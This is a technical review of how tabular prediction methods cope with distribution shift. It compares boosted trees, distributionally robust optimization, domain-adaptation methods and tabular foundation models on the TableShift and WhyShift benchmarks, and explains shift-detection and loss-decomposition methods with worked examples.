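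CatBoost's average lead also depends heavily on one task, predicting whether a stay in intensive care will last more than three days. On the target data, CatBoost is 67.4% accurate and Group DRO is 54.4% accurate, the same as always giving one answer. This task accounts for more than half of CatBoost's lead over Group DRO on the nine shared tasks. Its table has so many columns that even a one-layer version of SAINT would need more than 13 billion parameters, so the result may reflect the table's width more than distribution shift.

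### WhyShift's 22 methods

Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods on WhyShift's seven featured source-target pairs, trying 200 configurations of each method on each pair. They too chose each method's configuration by its accuracy on validation rows from the source.

There were three simple models, three tree methods and five versions of DRO. The other 11 were fairness methods and methods for imbalanced data, which reweight or resample the training rows. The DRO methods used a plain neural network, and the other 11 used XGBoost. Using XGBoost for these 11 gives a cleaner comparison than most in TableShift, because a reweighted XGBoost model differs from ordinary XGBoost only in the reweighting. The imbalance and fairness methods did not clearly improve on ordinary XGBoost, either in target accuracy or in how much accuracy they lost under the shift.

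Trees were competitive on the target in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy between source and target as the other methods did. Liu and colleagues suggest that trees do well on the target simply because they fit the source better, which would mean they are no more robust than the other methods.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) did well on the shifts from young to older Californians, from Mississippi to Hawaii and from New York City to Bogotá, but worse in the other settings. No method ranked consistently across the seven settings, and even with the same source and task, the rankings changed a lot from one target to another. For models trained on data from Nebraska, for example, the method that does best in Louisiana may not do best in Ohio.

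Some of the methods also had little useful information. Group DRO needs labelled groups in the source, and the researchers gave it sex for the census tasks and the hour of the day for the traffic tasks. Neither has an obvious connection with the differences between California and Puerto Rico. In TableShift, the groups were the source domains themselves, such as regions or routes of admission, but Group DRO still performed slightly worse on average than the plain network.

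The data used to choose a configuration also mattered. For the move from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues tried three selection rules based on source data: the best average accuracy, the smallest difference between subgroups and the best accuracy in the worst-off subgroup. The results were similar. When they used labelled validation rows from the target instead, both DRO and the trees improved substantially. The 200 configurations they tried evidently included good ones that couldn't be identified from source data. The published rankings therefore apply to people who have no labelled data from the target, and the order could differ for those who do.

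The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also finds that robust methods perform no better than ordinary ones. It reports that the choice of underlying model and settings affected DRO's performance more than the set of distributions that DRO guards against.

### What rankings leave unexplained

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. In TableShift, Group DRO differs from CatBoost in its training objective and in being a neural network, so either could explain its lower target accuracy. Comparing Group DRO with the plain network mostly isolates the effect of the objective, and their accuracies on the nine shared tasks are close, at 79.1% and 79.5%. On this evidence, the Group DRO objective makes little difference to a plain network, and most of the accuracy gap with CatBoost comes from the choice of model.

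The rankings also do not show what share of a loss was avoidable. Measuring this requires fitting a model to labelled target data. Nor do the rankings distinguish X-shift from Y|X-shift, since both can produce the same target accuracy.

### How a tabular foundation model predicts

The three comparisons predate current tabular foundation models, the best known of which are TabPFN and TabICL. Unlike the methods in the table above, these models make predictions on a new dataset without updating their weights.

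*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes how prior-fitted networks (PFNs), such as TabPFN and TabICL, are pretrained on millions of artificial tables. For each table, a program draws a random data-generating process, often a structural causal model, in which some variables are computed from others with added noise. The process generates labelled rows and query rows. The network predicts the outcomes of the query rows from their other columns and the labelled rows, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error. After enough tables, it can predict outcomes for tables it has never seen.

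To use the model, one passes it all the labelled source rows together with the new row, and it returns a probability in a single pass. What it approximates is a weighted average over possible processes:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here D is the set of labelled rows, x is the new row and θ is a possible data-generating process. The term p(θ | D) is the probability of that process given the labelled rows, and p(y | x, θ) is the probability of label y for the new row under that process. Suppose there were only two possible processes, A and B. A gives the new row a 0.9 chance of a yes, and B gives it 0.3. If the labelled rows make A three times as probable as B, the predicted chance of a yes is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

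This calculation assumes that the new row comes from the same process as the labelled rows. That is always true in pretraining, because both come from the same draw. So when the labelled rows are from California and the new row is from Puerto Rico, the model makes its prediction as if the new row were also from California. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, a 2024 variant, includes processes that evolve over time in its pretraining. But it did not remove the losses in a test by Nguyen and colleagues on 14 datasets, half of them images or text.

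Boosted trees now share the lead with foundation models on ordinary benchmarks, but *Beyond IID* still ranks tuned trees and conventional networks ahead when the test rows come from new groups. On TALENT, a collection of 300 tables, *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) lists XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost among the leading methods, along with newer neural networks such as RealMLP, TabR and ModernNCA.

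### Foundation models on TableShift tasks

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine foundation models on three TableShift tasks: HELOC, childhood lead and voting. The models were four versions of TabPFN, two of TabICL, and Mitra, LimiX and TabFM. The researchers used each model with its default settings and repeated the experiments with five random seeds.

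AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" row than to a randomly chosen "no" row. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The fall in AUC from source to target ranged from 0.003 for voting to 0.060 for childhood lead. On voting, most of the models had a source AUC between 0.88 and 0.90. Models with a higher source AUC also tended to have a higher target AUC.

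These falls in AUC can't be compared with the much larger loss of accuracy on HELOC, 22.6 points, because AUC depends only on how a model orders the rows. If the outcome becomes more common and the "yes" and "no" rows are otherwise unchanged, accuracy can fall sharply while AUC stays the same. AUC is more informative than accuracy for childhood lead, where every method in TableShift was only as accurate as giving the same answer for every child. The foundation models could rank the children in the source data by risk, but they ranked those in poorer households less well.

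The study can't show whether foundation models are better than trees under shift, because it includes no boosted-tree model. TableShift's own results don't provide that comparison, because they are accuracies and the voting data differ. Loza and colleagues trained on 37,548 people, while TableShift's version has 8,280 people in total, including those in the target domain.

They also compare models pretrained on real tables with models pretrained on artificial ones, and find that the "real" group has slightly higher target AUC but no smaller gap. This comparison can't show the effect of real pretraining data, because they put the TabPFN models and TabFM in the "real" group while themselves describing the original TabPFN as pretrained on millions of artificial datasets and TabFM on hundreds of millions. Nguyen and colleagues also describe TabPFN's pretraining data as artificial.

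The reported results are also inconsistent. One passage reports that every model did worse on the target, while another mentions a few that did marginally better. Either way, the changes are small for most combinations of model and task.

Several of the models had trouble with tables of ordinary size. Mitra accepts at most 10,000 training rows. LimiX could not use all 11,807 training rows of the childhood lead task at once, even on a graphics card with 47 gigabytes of memory. The voting task has no results for LimiX or TabFM because they required too much computation. Boosted trees, by contrast, easily handle the more than 1.2 million training rows in TableShift's income task.

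### Detecting a harmful shift

Nguyen and colleagues (November 2026) ask whether a user could find out that a foundation model is failing without waiting for the outcomes. Their method, CALD, needs some labelled source rows, called anchors, and an unlabelled batch of rows from the new population. It briefly retrains the final part of the model to predict the anchors' labels correctly and to differ from the model's original predictions on the new batch.

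If the new batch resembles the source, the model can't easily change its predictions on the batch without disturbing the anchors, so its loss on the anchors stays high. If the batch is very different, the model can change its predictions there without disturbing the anchors, so the anchor loss falls further. The researchers first run the procedure on 50 batches from the source to find the normal range of anchor losses, then raise an alarm when a new batch's loss is in the lowest 5% of that range.

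Seven of the 14 datasets are ordinary tables. The table below shows how much accuracy changed in the target, and how often CALD raised an alarm when applied to TabPFN and to TabICL.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | Alarms, TabPFN | Alarms, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | +9.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes readmission | +2.3 | 92% | 100% |
| Credit default | −2.8 | 100% | 24% |
| ACS income | −3.1 | 2% | 58% |
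| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 98% | 100% |
| Heart disease | −15.6 | 71% | 71% |
| Forest cover type | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy rose on two of the seven tables and fell by less than five points on three more, a drop the researchers count as harmless. The two large losses were on heart disease and forest cover. The forest cover split is extreme because the target contains land at elevations with a quite different mix of tree species. On Adult, the target group is women, and a model that tends to predict a low income is right more often for them.

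CALD's alarms were a poor indicator of harm on these tabular datasets. With TabPFN, CALD raised alarms more often for diabetes readmission, where accuracy improved, than for heart disease, where accuracy fell by 15.6 points. It did better on the image and text datasets. Nguyen and colleagues found that none of the 15 existing detectors they tried had a better overall balance between missed harms and false alarms than CALD.

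They also give a formula that explains why harm is so hard to detect from the rows alone. Let r be how many times as common a case is in the target as in the source, where a case is a row together with its outcome. Let e be 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then:

loss of accuracy = average over source cases of (r − 1) × e

A change in the mix of easy and hard rows can lower or raise a model's accuracy. In an invented example, 70% of source rows are easy, with a 10% error rate, and 30% are hard, with a 40% error rate, so the overall error rate is 19%. If the target is half easy and half hard, the error rate rises to 25%. If the target is 90% easy, it falls to 13%. Both shifts change the mix by 20 percentage points, but the first lowers accuracy by six points and the second raises it by six. A detector that reacts to how different the rows look would respond to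 both shifts.

A more basic limitation of CALD for tabular data is that it uses no outcomes from the target, so Nguyen and colleagues exclude pure label shift and conditional shift from its scope. In the example of the diabetic patients with or without help at home, the rows are identical in both places, so no method that uses only the rows can detect the change in risk.

### Additive models and regression

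Nearly all the evidence so far concerns yes-or-no outcomes. *Wild-Tab* (2023) is a benchmark of distribution shift for tabular regression, where the outcome is a number. In another November 2026 paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues compare LightGBM with an additive model on regression tasks and find a kind of shift on which trees usually do worse.

Their model, CoGA2M, is a generalised additive model with pairs, or GA2M. It predicts the outcome by adding up one smooth curve for each column and one smooth surface for each pair of columns:

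prediction = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

On TALENT's ordinary splits, it ranked 11th among about 30 models for regression and seventh for classification, so it is a respectable but not outstanding general method.

To create a shift, the researchers cut a connected region out of the middle of each dataset and used the rows inside it as the target. A search algorithm moved the region to find places where a simple model, trained on the remaining rows, predicted badly. The researchers found suitable regions in 40 of 48 datasets with only numerical columns. They then dropped the datasets where both models failed on the target, both were almost perfect on it, or neither could learn the source, which left 22.

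The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. CoGA2M, an additive model, had a smaller drop than LightGBM on 18 of the 22 datasets and a higher target score on 16 of those 18. On the other two, LightGBM dropped more but still scored higher in the target. In the "houses" data, for example, CoGA2M fell from 0.810 to 0.568 and LightGBM from 0.839 to 0.573.

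On average, CoGA2M's drop was 0.25 smaller than LightGBM's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.49. Two datasets account for more than 60% of that average. In one, which covers laptop prices, LightGBM scored −2.36 in the target and CoGA2M scored −0.01, so neither model was useful. The median difference, 0.12, is a better guide to a typical dataset.

The additive model probably does better because a smooth curve can continue sensibly across a region with no data, especially if the effect of each column can be learned from rows elsewhere. The test isolates X-shift, because the relationship between columns and outcome is the same inside and outside the region. The result suggests that trees should not be the automatic choice when the target contains combinations of values that the source lacks. But the regions came from a search for difficult cases, and none corresponds to a real state,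 hospital or year.

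## Why robustness methods rarely beat boosted trees

Boosted trees are trained as if the target data will look the same as the source data. Robustness methods are designed for targets that differ, yet on TableShift and WhyShift they are seldom more accurate than boosted trees on the target data. There are at least four possible explanations, and each can be partly checked against published results.

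### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average loss on the source rows, where the loss measures how bad a prediction is for one row. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces that average with a worst case. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DRO*, which describes a software library for these methods, write the objective as:

min over f of [ max over Q in 𝒫 of E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] ]

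Here f is the model, ℓ is the loss and Q is a possible target distribution. The ambiguity set 𝒫 contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. For each candidate model, DRO finds the distribution in 𝒫 that gives the highest average loss, then picks the model for which this worst-case loss is lowest. The model's average loss on the real target is guaranteed not to exceed its worst-case loss, but only if the target lies inside 𝒫.

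DRO methods differ mainly in how they define the set. Let r be the frequency of a case (a row and its outcome) under Q divided by its frequency in the training data.

- **Chi-square DRO** allows any Q for which the average of (r − 1)² over the training data is at most ρ, the radius.
- **CVaR-DRO** allows any Q in which r never exceeds 1/α. With α = 0.1, no case can count more than ten times its usual weight, so the worst case is the average loss over the worst-predicted tenth of the data.
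- **Group DRO** allows any mixture of labelled groups in the source. A mixture can't have a higher loss than its worst group, so the method minimises the loss of that group.

In the chi-square version, the worst-case loss is the mean loss plus √(ρ × the variance of the loss), as long as no case's weight would have to fall below zero. Minimizing this sum can therefore favor a model with a somewhat higher average loss if its losses are more even.

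All three sets only reweight cases already in the source, so a kind of row that the source lacks has zero weight in every distribution they allow, however large the radius. Sets based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far values must move to turn one distribution into another, can cover new rows. The library has 14 formulations, including versions of CVaR-DRO that let only the distribution of the columns change, or only the distribution of the outcome given the columns. The two 2023 suites tested the chi-square, CVaR and group versions.

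### Hedging on one row

Take the row from the introduction that describes a 70-year-old diabetic patient. The probability of a return to hospital is 0.70 in the source and 0.40 in the target, because fewer target patients lack help at home. Suppose that a DRO method guards against shifts in this row alone, and let q be the probability of a return in a possible target. The average of (r − 1)² is then:

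0.7 × (q/0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × ((1 − q)/0.3 − 1)² = (q − 0.7)² / 0.21

For q = 0.40 this comes to 0.43, so a chi-square set of radius 0.43 is just large enough to contain the real target. The set also contains every probability from 0.40 to 1.00, because a rise of 0.30 counts as much as a fall of 0.30. CVaR-DRO with α = 0.5 happens to allow the same range.

Now let the loss be log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A prediction of 0.50 has a log-loss of 0.693 whatever q is. Any higher prediction does worse if q is 0.40, and any lower one does worse if q is 1.00. The worst-case predictor therefore predicts 0.50. The table compares this prediction with those for a smaller radius and for no hedging.

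| Radius | Range of q allowed | Prediction | Log-loss in source | Log-loss in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.70 only | 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.865 |
| 0.10 | 0.56 to 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.655 | 0.721 |
| 0.43 | 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Best prediction for the target | – | 0.40 | 0.795 | 0.673 |

The hedge removes most of the avoidable target log-loss, but the method has not learned that the target value is 0.40. It would have produced the same output if the true value had been 0.95, and the hedge would then have increased the loss.

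The hedge is less useful for accuracy, the main metric both suites report. At any radius below 0.19, the prediction stays above 0.50 and still counts as a yes. At 0.19 and above, it is exactly 0.50, so it never becomes a no, which is the right answer for most target patients with this row.

This applies to more than one row. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* examines worst-case reweighting for classification, and a short calculation gives some reason to doubt that it helps. If a classifier's error rate on the source is e, its worst-case error rate is e/α under CVaR and e + √(ρe(1 − e)) under chi-square, up to a maximum of 1. Neither expression depends on which rows the classifier gets wrong, and both rise with e, so the classifier with the fewest source errors also has the lowest worst-case error rate. Under CVaR with α = 0.5, a classifier with 20%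 errors has a worst case of 40%, and one with 25% errors has 50%. In practice DRO minimises a smooth loss such as log-loss, so it produces different models from ordinary training, but the calculation gives no reason to expect them to be more accurate. The calculation does not cover Group DRO, whose worst case depends on which group the errors fall in.

In a real table, the radius applies to all the rows together. If this row described a tenth of the patients and nothing else changed, a radius of 0.043 would be enough to include the target. But the same set would also allow changes to many other rows. The worst case is whichever allowed change raises the model's loss most, and that change may be in rows where the target doesn't differ.

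### Methods that compare source domains

Group DRO and the domain generalization methods also use the source domain of each row. Suppose the source has two hospitals, where patients with the row above return with probability 0.65 and 0.75. Group DRO, applied to this row with log-loss, predicts 0.65. This protects against any mixture of the two hospitals, but every such mixture has a return probability between 0.65 and 0.75, and the target's is 0.40.

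Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to learn features φ(x) of each row for which the same final classifier is best in every source domain. If a billing code correlates with readmission in one hospital but not in another, the method should learn to ignore the code. With a single source domain, there is no other domain to compare, so any choice of features meets this condition and IRM reduces to ordinary training.

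The theory behind such methods assumes that the outcome depends on its complete set of direct causes in the same way everywhere. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) concludes that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in the tabular datasets it studied. Missing columns are a likely reason. If help at home is a cause and no column records it, no choice of features can restore the stable relationship.

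Feature alignment instead tries to give the final classifier features that are similar across domains. The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) trains a second network, called the discriminator, to identify a row's domain from its features, and trains the main network to predict the outcome while making the discriminator fail. CORAL (correlation alignment) adds a penalty when the features are correlated differently in different domains. Both methods need at least two domains. One can be the target if unlabelled target rows are available, but in TableShift all the aligned domains came from the source.

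Gardner and colleagues point out that the user also has to know in advance which variable the shift will occur over, such as race in the diabetes task, and have data from at least two of its values. A lender planning to enter a new state can group its customers by state, but not by a difference it hasn't thought of.

### Sets that do not resemble real shifts

In the WhyShift paper, Liu and colleagues suggest that DRO's uneven results could come from guarding against a predefined set of shifts with no information about the target. This could happen in the example above, where the set extends equally in both directions but a real move from one hospital to another goes in only one.

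The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. If the type of shift explained DRO's results, DRO should do well on one type and badly on another. It was competitive on three of the seven featured pairs. One of these (younger to older Californians) is almost pure X-shift, and the other two are mainly Y|X-shift. These results show no clear pattern, though seven pairs are too few to rule one out.

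Liu and colleagues think the sets could be more refined. One way to test this, which neither of the 2023 suites tried, would be to measure how outcomes differ among a few states, build the set from those differences and try it on other states.

### Neural networks against trees

Both suites ran DRO on plain neural networks, so it could have performed worse than boosted trees because of the network rather than the objective. Group DRO made little difference to the plain network's performance, but a weak network might also prevent a good objective from improving results.

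In an appendix, Gardner and colleagues tried Group DRO on three stronger networks: FT-Transformer, ResNet and NODE, which is designed to behave like a collection of trees. They used five tasks and tuned each combination in the usual way. The table gives target accuracy in percent, first with ordinary training and then with Group DRO.

| Task | FT-Transformer | NODE | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| College Scorecard | 85.9 → 81.5 | 84.4 → 83.5 | 85.4 → 82.4 |
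| Food stamps | 81.6 → 79.5 | 82.2 → 82.2 | 82.0 → 81.8 |
| Hypertension | 60.4 → 60.8 | 59.7 → 59.2 | 60.8 → 59.0 |
| Voting | 85.5 → 85.8 | 85.1 → 86.0 | 83.6 → 84.7 |
| Childhood lead | 92.0 → 92.0 | 92.0 → 92.0 | 92.0 → 92.0 |

The childhood lead task is uninformative because answering "no" for every child gives 92.0% accuracy. Hypertension is hard to interpret because TableShift counts it as having only one source domain, and with a single group, Group DRO is the same as ordinary training. That leaves nine comparisons on three tasks. Group DRO was less accurate in five, equal in one and more accurate in three. Those three were all on voting, where the target test set has only 2,772 people.

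Some of these differences are probably noise. The ordinary FT-Transformer had a target accuracy of 85.9% on College Scorecard, but when the researchers retrained it with two other random seeds, it scored 85.0% and 83.0%. The drop to 81.5% with Group DRO is larger than that range, but not by much. There is no evidence here that a stronger network makes Group DRO worthwhile.

Gardner and colleagues conclude that Group DRO may mainly help weak models such as the plain network. Even this limited claim seems too favorable, because Group DRO was slightly less accurate than the plain network on the nine tasks that 17 methods completed.

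The hybrid experiments still contain no boosted trees. In their earlier study of subgroups, Gardner and colleagues described the robust losses as incompatible with existing ways of training trees, because the losses require a model whose predictions change smoothly with its parameters. This obstacle is more practical than fundamental, since boosting needs only each row's weight and the slope of the loss at its current prediction. A program could find the worst-predicted rows after each new tree, raise their weights and fit the next tree to the reweighted errors.

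In WhyShift, Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison by running imbalance methods on XGBoost, including Just Train Twice, which trains a model, gives more weight to the rows it got wrong and trains again. These methods did not clearly improve on ordinary XGBoost. The confounding is real and probably explains much of why DRO does worse than trees, but researchers have found little benefit when they kept the model fixed and changed only the objective or the weights.

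### Choosing settings with the wrong data

A DRO method has a radius or an α to set, on top of the usual settings of a network. Both suites chose these by accuracy on source rows, and the example of the diabetic patient shows why that is awkward. In the table of predictions above, source log-loss gets worse with every increase in the radius from zero. Source accuracy can't distinguish between the smaller radii, because they all lead to the same prediction, "yes". With plenty of source data, selecting on source log-loss therefore favours the least robust version of the method.

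This may partly explain why DRO and the plain network have nearly the same average target accuracy on TableShift's nine shared tasks, 79.4% and 79.5%. The published results do not include the radii the search selected, so this is a conjecture.

How well source accuracy guides the choice of configuration depends on the shift. Liu and colleagues plotted source accuracy against target accuracy for all the configurations of their 22 methods. For the shift from younger to older Californians, a straight line fitted to the points explains 84% of the variation in target accuracy. It explains 19% for California to Puerto Rico and 4% for road accidents in California and Oregon. Picking the configuration with the best source accuracy is therefore sensible for the age shift, but close to picking at random for the accident data.

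For the move to Puerto Rico, tuning on labelled target rows improved both DRO and trees but hardly helped the imbalance methods. Tuning on the wrong data therefore helps explain why all the methods had low target accuracy on this pair, but it explains less well why DRO in particular failed to beat trees. The experiment also covers only one pair, and an extreme one. TableShift sets aside target validation rows in every task (5,431 households for food stamps, for example), so a similar test on 15 more tasks would be fairly easy.

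Trees seem to be less sensitive to a poor choice of settings. In the subgroup study, Gardner and colleagues found that the accuracy of tree models varied less across settings, even after they removed those that had performed badly on every dataset. Trees also had good accuracy in the worst-off group whichever measure the researchers used to select them, while robust and fairness methods often did well on one measure, such as the CVaR loss, and poorly on another. The study covered groups within one population, so it doesn't establish that trees are equally easy to tune for a new state or hospital.

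### Alignment can move the loss elsewhere

Aligning the features of two domains does not ensure that those features relate to the label in the same way in both. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) tested this for DANN on classifying land use from satellite images. The training images date from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 onwards, with a different mix of world regions. DANN had labelled training images and unlabelled target images, so it could align the training data with the actual target.

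DANN was no more accurate on the target than an ordinarily trained network. To find out why, the researchers applied DISDE (Distribution Shift Decomposition) to the features in each network's second-to-last layer. DISDE divides a loss of accuracy between a change in the mix of inputs and a change in how the outcome depends on them. For the ordinary network, most of the loss came from target images whose features were uncommon or harder to classify. DANN lost less accuracy in this way, as intended, but it lost much more than the ordinary network did because the same features now went with different labels, so its total loss was about the same.

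When the share of positive cases differs between source and target, perfectly aligning their features forces errors that a network free to represent the domains differently might avoid. Suppose 20% of source cases and 50% of target cases are positive, and alignment has made the distribution of features identical in the two. Any classifier that uses only these features must then predict "yes" equally often in both. If it predicts "yes" for 20% of cases, it is wrong on at least 30% of the target. If it predicts "yes" for 50%, it is wrong on at least 30% of the source.

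The satellite test is good evidence for that network and dataset, and the same could easily happen in tables, where Y|X-shift is thought to be more common. But none of the comparisons above repeats the diagnosis on a table. TableShift's results are suggestive at most. On hospital readmission, DANN is only as accurate as a constant answer, with 58.4% in the source and 50.6% in the target. A network that ignores its input is perfectly aligned, so the alignment penalty could have pushed DANN toward a constant answer. But TabTransformer, which has no such penalty, scored almost the same (58.4% and 50.7%), so ordinary training problems could explain both results.

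### What trees contribute

Boosted trees may do better partly because they are good at tabular data and fit the source better, as Liu and colleagues suggest. On TableShift, Gardner and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy over all tasks and models, which seems to support this.

Much of that correlation, however, reflects the difference between easy and hard tasks. Unemployment is easy to predict in both domains and readmission is hard in both, whatever the method. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether the model with the better source fit wins on a given task. WhyShift's plots are more direct evidence, and they show a weak link on several pairs, including California to Puerto Rico. A better source fit is a reasonable explanation for the trees' results under mild shifts or X-shift, but an incomplete one under strong Y|X-shift.

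The trees' ability to fit abrupt changes in the outcome may also matter in the target, but this is a conjecture. Grinsztajn and colleagues identified this advantage on ordinary random splits, and neither suite included a test with smoothed outcomes to see whether the trees' lead in the target would disappear. A flexible fit can also be a disadvantage, since the additive model of Dimitriadis and colleagues lost less accuracy than LightGBM in regions with no training data.

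### What defenders of robust methods reply

Developers of robust methods have several answers to these results, the most important being that DRO no longer has to run on a neural network. Liu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on WhyShift, built a library that modifies LightGBM and XGBoost to minimise worst-case losses. It offers 79 combinations of a set and a model. This removes the technical obstacle, but the paper measures running time and gives no target accuracies for the tree versions, so it doesn't show whether they beat ordinary trees.

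The same paper notes that programs can solve the DRO problem exactly for linear and kernel models, but that only approximate methods exist for neural networks and trees. If DRO does poorly on a network, the cause could therefore be a failure to find the worst-case optimum rather than a flaw in the objective. Exact solutions used to be too slow for large tables. The researchers rewrote the calculations and cut one method's running time on 10,000 rows from more than two hours to under three seconds, which makes it feasible to compare exact DRO with ordinary training, at least for simple models.

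A second defence of DRO is that its handling of unusual rows can be improved. DRO gives more weight to rows with high losses, and in a table many of these are people who had unlikely outcomes. Among the diabetic patients, they are the 30% who did not return. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) developed DORO, a version of DRO meant to be less sensitive to outliers, and report that it improves the accuracy and stability of CVaR and chi-square DRO on large modern datasets. WhyShift and the subgroup study both tested DORO on tables. In the subgroup study, its CVaR version had the best worst-group accuracy on one of eight datasets, Adult, and the margin was not statistically significant.

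*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* finds that a very large network can fit its training data perfectly. Every group's training loss is then near zero, so group DRO has nothing left to correct. The paper's remedy is stronger regularisation, which limits how closely the network can fit the data. The problem could matter for the intensive-care tables, which have over 1,000 columns and fewer than 10,000 training rows. It is less likely to matter for the census tasks, where many people share the same ten or so recorded facts but have different outcomes, so no model can fit them all.

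Finally, a benchmark that scores one target at a time may be the wrong test for a method designed to limit the worst-case loss. In the worked example, the hedged prediction has a log-loss of 0.693 throughout the range it guards against, while the ordinary prediction varies between 0.357 and 0.865. An insurer or a hospital might reasonably prefer the hedged prediction. This objection applies somewhat to benchmarks that score average accuracy, but less to the subgroup study, which scored the worst-off group directly and still found trees at least as good. For shifts between places, the fair comparison would be ordinary XGBoost against DRO on XGBoost, tuned equally and scored on the worst of many targets.

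## Dividing a loss of accuracy between covariate and conditional shift

DISDE, which Cai and colleagues used to diagnose the satellite-image network, estimates how much of a model's loss of accuracy comes from X-shift and how much from Y|X-shift. It needs a trained model, labelled source rows not used in training, and enough labelled target rows to test the model, but not necessarily enough to train a new one.

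### Comparing the same rows in both places

Let P be the source, Q the target, and ℓ(f(x), y) the loss of model f on one row, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The conditional risk is the model's average loss on rows with the same columns x. It has one value in each place:

R_P(x) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y) | X = x]

R_Q(x) = E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y) | X = x]

The model's loss in the source is the average of R_P(x) over the source's rows, and its loss in the target is the average of R_Q(x) over the target's rows.

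The difference R_Q(x) − R_P(x) is the effect of Y|X-shift on rows with covariates x. It is defined only for values of x that occur in both the source and the target. If the source has nobody over 80, no method can determine from the data whether 81-year-olds would have had different outcomes there.

DISDE therefore compares the two risks on an artificial population, the shared distribution S, which contains only rows found in both places. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of a row in the source and the target, its frequency in S is:

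s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The symbol ∝ means that the values are rescaled to add up to one. Rows that are common in both places get the most weight. When the two frequencies are very unequal, the weight before rescaling is close to the smaller one. For example, a row that makes up 1% of the source and 50% of the target gets 0.0098.

DISDE then goes from source to target in three steps and changes one thing at a time. E_S is an average over the shared population, and E_P and E_Q are averages over the source and the target:

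target loss − source loss =

- E_S[R_P(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)] (X-shift, from the source's rows to the shared rows)
- \+ E_S[R_Q(X)] − E_S[R_P(X)] (Y|X-shift, on the shared rows)
- \+ E_Q[R_Q(X)] − E_S[R_Q(X)] (X-shift, from the shared rows to the target's rows)

The intermediate averages cancel, so the terms always add up to the full change. If the source-to-shared term is large, the target has more of the rows that the model already did badly on in the source, and reweighting the source data may help. If the shared-to-target term is large, the model does badly on rows that were rare or absent in the source, and the remedy is to collect more of them. A large Y|X term suggests that the user needs new labels from the target or additional columns. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two X terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so adding them together is often sensible.

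### An example with two kinds of row

Suppose that X takes only two values, a and b.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source rows | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of target rows | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Share of shared rows | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error rate in the source | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Error rate in the target | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The shared shares are equal because pq/(p + q) is 0.16 for both values. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14 in the source and 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.44 in the target. On the shared rows it is 0.20 with the source's error rates and 0.35 with the target's. The rise of 0.30 therefore divides into:

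- 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06 from X-shift (source to shared)
- 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 from Y|X-shift
- 0.44 − 0.35 = 0.09 from X-shift (shared to target)

Each type of shift accounts for half of the loss. But the last term uses the target's error rates, so it reflects more than the change in the mix of rows. With the source's error rates, the same change in mix would add only 0.06. The other 0.03 arises because b became both more common and harder to predict.

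### Estimating the terms with a classifier

Nobody can sample from the shared population directly, and with dozens of columns it is hard to estimate p(x) and q(x) for every possible row. DISDE avoids this by training a second model, the domain classifier, to tell source rows from target rows:

1. Measure the average loss of the model under diagnosis on the source rows and on the target rows.
2. Pool the rows, label each one by its origin, and train the domain classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that a row with columns x came from the target.
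3. Weight each source row by π(x) and each target row by 1 − π(x).
4. Take the weighted average loss in each group, which gives E_S[R_P(X)] and E_S[R_Q(X)].
5. Subtract neighbouring averages to get the three terms.

The weights in step 3 are for a pool with equal numbers of rows from each place, where π(x) = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). Multiplying this by the source frequency p(x) gives pq/(p + q), as required. In the example, π is 0.2 for a and 0.8 for b. Of 1,000 source rows, 800 are a with weight 0.2 and 200 are b with weight 0.8, so each kind has a total weight of 160. If the target supplies a fraction α of the pool, dividing both weights by (1 − α)π + α(1 − π) corrects for the imbalance.

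Because a classifier can memorise where its own training rows came from, Cai and colleagues split the data into parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the others. They estimate each term's uncertainty by repeating the calculation on resampled data. For a model moved from West Virginia to Maryland, the standard errors were between about 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points, so a term of one point would be hard to distinguish from zero.

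### How the choice of weights changes the percentage

In the two-value example, Y|X-shift raises the error rate by 0.1 for a and by 0.2 for b. Its average effect depends on the proportions of a and b in the population used for averaging. That can be the shared population, but since both values occur in both the source and the target, one could also average over the rows of either.

| Rows used to measure Y\|X-shift | Y\|X term | Total X-shift | Y\|X part of the loss |
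|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.12 | 0.18 | 40% |
| Shared | 0.15 | 0.15 | 50% |
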